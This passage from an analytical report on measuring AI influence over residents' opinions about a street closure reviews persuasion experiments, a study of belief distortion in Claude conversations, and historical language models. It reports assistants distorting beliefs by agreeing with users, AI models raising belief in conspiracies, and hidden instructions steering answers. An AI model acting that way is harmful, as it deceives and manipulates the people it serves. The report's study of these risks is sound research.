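The covert effect may be smaller than 1 point or several times as large. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations, more than twice the estimated effect. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow the margin, but only to about ±0.05 if those answers had a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones. The experiment is good evidence that the covert effect was small, but it gives only a rough estimate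 of its size.

The chatbot waited for the subject to come up, so the result also doesn't show what an assistant could do by raising it. The study lasted eight weeks and can't show the effect of five years of use. Everyone in it had a chatbot, so it measured the effect of a hidden instruction, while the council's panel compares people who use AI with people who don't. A small average effect can still matter. If 100,000 people vote on the closure and AI moves 1% of them from one side to the other, the margin changes by 2,000 votes.

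Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results from experiments have not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of similar persuasion. He is right to treat experimental and real-world persuasion as separate questions. But a lack of evidence is only weak support for there being no effect if nobody has run a study that could have detected one. The council's panel would probably miss an effect smaller than about 12 points if it interviewed different people in each round, and most cities don't have even a panel like that.

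### Signs of harm in real conversations

Researchers can also look for influence by reading what people and AI systems write to each other. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. The definition comes with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could tell them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

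A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One AI model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated that potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written.

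| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. When the assistant distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what the user already thought, and only rarely by inventing facts. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether influence is harmless.

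The researchers found that over 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The researchers couldn't see what users believed before the conversation or did afterwards unless users mentioned it. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't rule out that a user who adopted a conspiracy theory got it from a web forum instead. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret taking an assistant's advice may never tell it, and people who don't notice a distortion can't report it.

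The rates are also per conversation, but the council would want to know how many people are affected. A resident who has one conversation a day has about 1,826 in five years. At a rate of 0.048%, such residents would average almost one conversation each with signs of distorted beliefs, but a few very vulnerable people could account for nearly all of those conversations.

Moderate or severe potential became more common in ratings that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Newer models may have caused this, or a different kind of user may have started sending feedback. Without a fixed panel of users, the researchers couldn't tell which.

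*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by simulating users with AI models. In 48,540 simulated conversations, ten leading models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for it. An evaluator could use such a test to find out which assistants are likely to flatter or mislead people, but it can't show that any resident changed their mind, because no residents took part.

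### Language models trained only on old text

All of these methods require opinions recorded at the time. For periods without such records, some researchers hope to learn about past attitudes from language models trained only on old text.

An ordinary model isn't suitable because it has read about later events. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare it to a historian who can't study the Munich Agreement of 1938 without knowing about the Holocaust. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that telling a modern model to write as somebody from the past didn't produce convincing results. Training it further on old text helped, but readers could still tell its output from real writing of the period.

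The alternative is to train a model from the beginning on text from before a chosen date:

| Model | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 80 billion | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Talkie-1930 | 260 billion | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion | 1913 |

The cutoff is the latest date the developers meant to allow. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that Talkie's texts don't all come from 1930. TypewriterLM's run from 1700 to 1913, and most are from the nineteenth century. So even if every text is dated correctly, a model doesn't give a snapshot of its cutoff year.

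Later text easily gets into a collection of older text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) mentions misdated documents and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages can also insert facts from its own training. The developers filtered their texts for anachronisms, but Talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. It had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

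*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces two of TypewriterLM's leaks to a cataloguing convention. Libraries may date a journal by the year it began, so a 1964 volume of a journal founded in 1890 can be dated 1890. The model learned about the Civil Rights Act this way.

Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also give it modern habits. Talkie's developers had one modern Claude model judge its answers and another chat with it, and an earlier version spoke in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM, limiting its training answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

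Developers test the cutoff in two main ways. One is to measure a model's surprise at descriptions of dated events, calculated from the probability it gives each next character. A probability of 1 in 2 means 1 bit of surprise, and 1 in 8 means 3 bits. Averaged over thousands of events, surprise should rise after the cutoff. It rose for Talkie and TypewriterLM but stayed roughly flat for a modern model.

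The other way is to ask directly. Luo and colleagues put 1,744 questions about historical events to several models and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some real information:

| Model | Correct on events before its cutoff | Correct on events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, trained for conversation | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, best version on earlier events | 6.2% | 0.1% |

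A model with a poor memory will pass this test even if it has read a lot of later text, so the excellent results in the right-hand column don't prove that little later text leaked in. TypewriterLM's 0.1% means it got about one later event right. If it recalls leaked events no better than those it was supposed to read about, that one answer suggests about 16 of the later events were in its training text. Talkie got none of the later events right by this standard, although its developers had found that it knew about the United Nations. Neither test would show whether later moral attitudes had leaked in, which matters more for research on opinion.

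Historical models also have trouble writing like people of their period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, but commercial models did better when the models had to write their own answers. No model was fully convincing yet, though the researchers saw progress.

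### Surviving texts and the people who left none

Suppose somebody fixes the leaks and the writing. The model would still have learned from what people published and libraries kept. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that such models represent the structure of surviving archives, not past minds or populations. It proposes a "validity ladder" with three kinds of claim, which might look like this for a model with a 1913 cutoff:

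| Kind of claim | Example | Further evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | The surviving texts often link motor cars with danger | A check of the texts themselves |
| Discursive | Danger was a common theme in public argument about motor cars | Evidence that the texts cover the main places where people argued |
| About a population | Most people thought that motor cars were dangerous | Evidence about people who left no texts |

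Surviving texts can misrepresent what a whole population thought. If 10% of a town's people wrote texts that survive, and 70% of those writers welcomed motor cars but only 40% of everyone else did, true support was 43%. A perfect model of the texts would estimate it at 70%, and more text from the same writers wouldn't reduce the error. TypewriterLM's text is 98% books from Harvard Library's collections, so it leaves out nearly everyone who never published a book.

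The evaluator could still use a dated model for a question about text. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mainly for finance, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. With the 2024 model, the evaluator could check how surprising a phrase that a chatbot uses often would have been that year, much as wordfreq shows how common single words used to be.

### ProgressGym and nine centuries of text

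*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses old text to address a different problem, which it calls **value lock-in**. AI systems could learn today's values, repeat them to millions of people and so make moral mistakes harder to correct. An influential assistant trained in a society where most people accepted slavery, for example, might have helped to keep slavery respectable.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained a small and a large model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These 18 models stand in for people of their time. Unlike TypewriterLM, they are versions of Meta's Llama 3 trained further on old text, so they kept their modern knowledge.

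To compare values, the researchers ask each model thousands of moral questions and reduce its answers to 19 numbers. They then set three tasks for methods of training an AI system. In the first, the system has to keep up with values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to anticipate later values. The third comes closest to the council's problem, because the AI system learns from the stand-in for humanity and the stand-in learns from the AI system's output. The researchers compare the result with how values changed in the historical models.

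In the first results, the best method was sometimes to keep retraining on the latest values and sometimes to project past trends forward. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also acknowledge that their texts have little cultural variety (over 99% are in English) and that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

They say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress. But their score for the second task rewards a system for being close to later values, with more weight on the more distant future. If a century became crueller than the one before, a system that predicted the cruelty would score well, so the score is a reasonable test of prediction but a poor measure of progress.

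### Does a baseline treat past opinion as correct?

If the council uses January 2027 as the baseline for every later opinion, it may seem to assume that residents were right then and that any change since is damage. But at that time some residents were misinformed, some had never thought about the street, and many had already been using AI for years.

This objection doesn't justify discarding the baseline, because we can use a record of earlier opinion to measure change without believing that opinion should have stayed the same. A survey from 1750 of attitudes to slavery would be valuable evidence of moral change, and nobody would have to want those attitudes back to use it. People who welcome a change also need a record of earlier opinion to show that it happened.

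The objection is much stronger against how officials may use the baseline. Suppose the council publishes a chart called "opinion drift" and tells AI companies to keep it below 2 points. A company would then break the rule if its assistant corrected a common mistake about the street, but not if it kept residents misinformed. The choice of questions can cause a similar problem. If the panel covers only shops and traffic, it will miss residents who have started to care about air quality.

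The council should therefore first report how much opinion changed and how much of the change AI probably caused. It should then report whether the change was for the better, which depends on standards that the panel can't supply. It would help to write those standards down in 2027, before anyone knows which side they will favour.

### How to tell learning from manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. The panel's totals can't be used to tell the two apart, since a resident who has learned something and one who has been fooled may both move from 2 to 4.

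Much of AI's persuasive effect seems to come from the facts it supplies. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. When it could supply facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when it was trying to persuade. Telling people in advance that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Belief fell much less when the system had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

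False facts can also persuade people, so this isn't necessarily learning. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who had heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterward. So the evaluator can't rely on residents' own reports to find out whether they learned something. More encouragingly, a later correction reversed the false belief, which also suggests a test.

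The collision question is the easiest for the council to check. The log lists 12 collisions on the street in 2027. Suppose it lists 12 again in 2031. If heavy users' average guess has fallen from 30 to 15, they have become better informed, and any drop in their support for the closure because the street seems safer looks like learning. If their average guess has risen to 45 and the saved samples show assistants exaggerating the danger, they have been misled.

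True statements can mislead as well. An assistant could mention lost trade in 80% of its answers and never mention that shops on a similar street gained customers. The council's samples would show this pattern but not its cause. The company might have instructed the assistant to oppose closures, or the assistant might have picked up the emphasis from newspapers. The evaluator would need the company's instructions and training records to find out. A hidden instruction would be deceptive even if every argument was sound, because residents would have judged the arguments differently if they had known about it.

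People can also change what they do without learning much or being deceived. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to receive information about inflation, talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes, do both or do neither. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of the economics hardly changed. It is normal to follow a doctor's or plumber's advice without understanding it. This becomes a problem if the advice is bad or serves somebody else's interests, and an evaluator can't tell whether either is true from how much people's behavior changed.

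Finally, the council could test whether heavy users keep their opinions about the closure after learning what their assistants left out. It would show the missing facts to a random half of the heavy users and a random half of the non-users, then ask everyone about the closure again. Any new argument may shift opinions a little, so the non-users provide a baseline. Suppose the facts lower support by 8 points among heavy users and 2 points among non-users. The extra 6 points would suggest that some of the heavy users' support had depended on not knowing those facts. With 250 people in each of the four groups, however, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference that way, the council would need about 2,200 people in each group.
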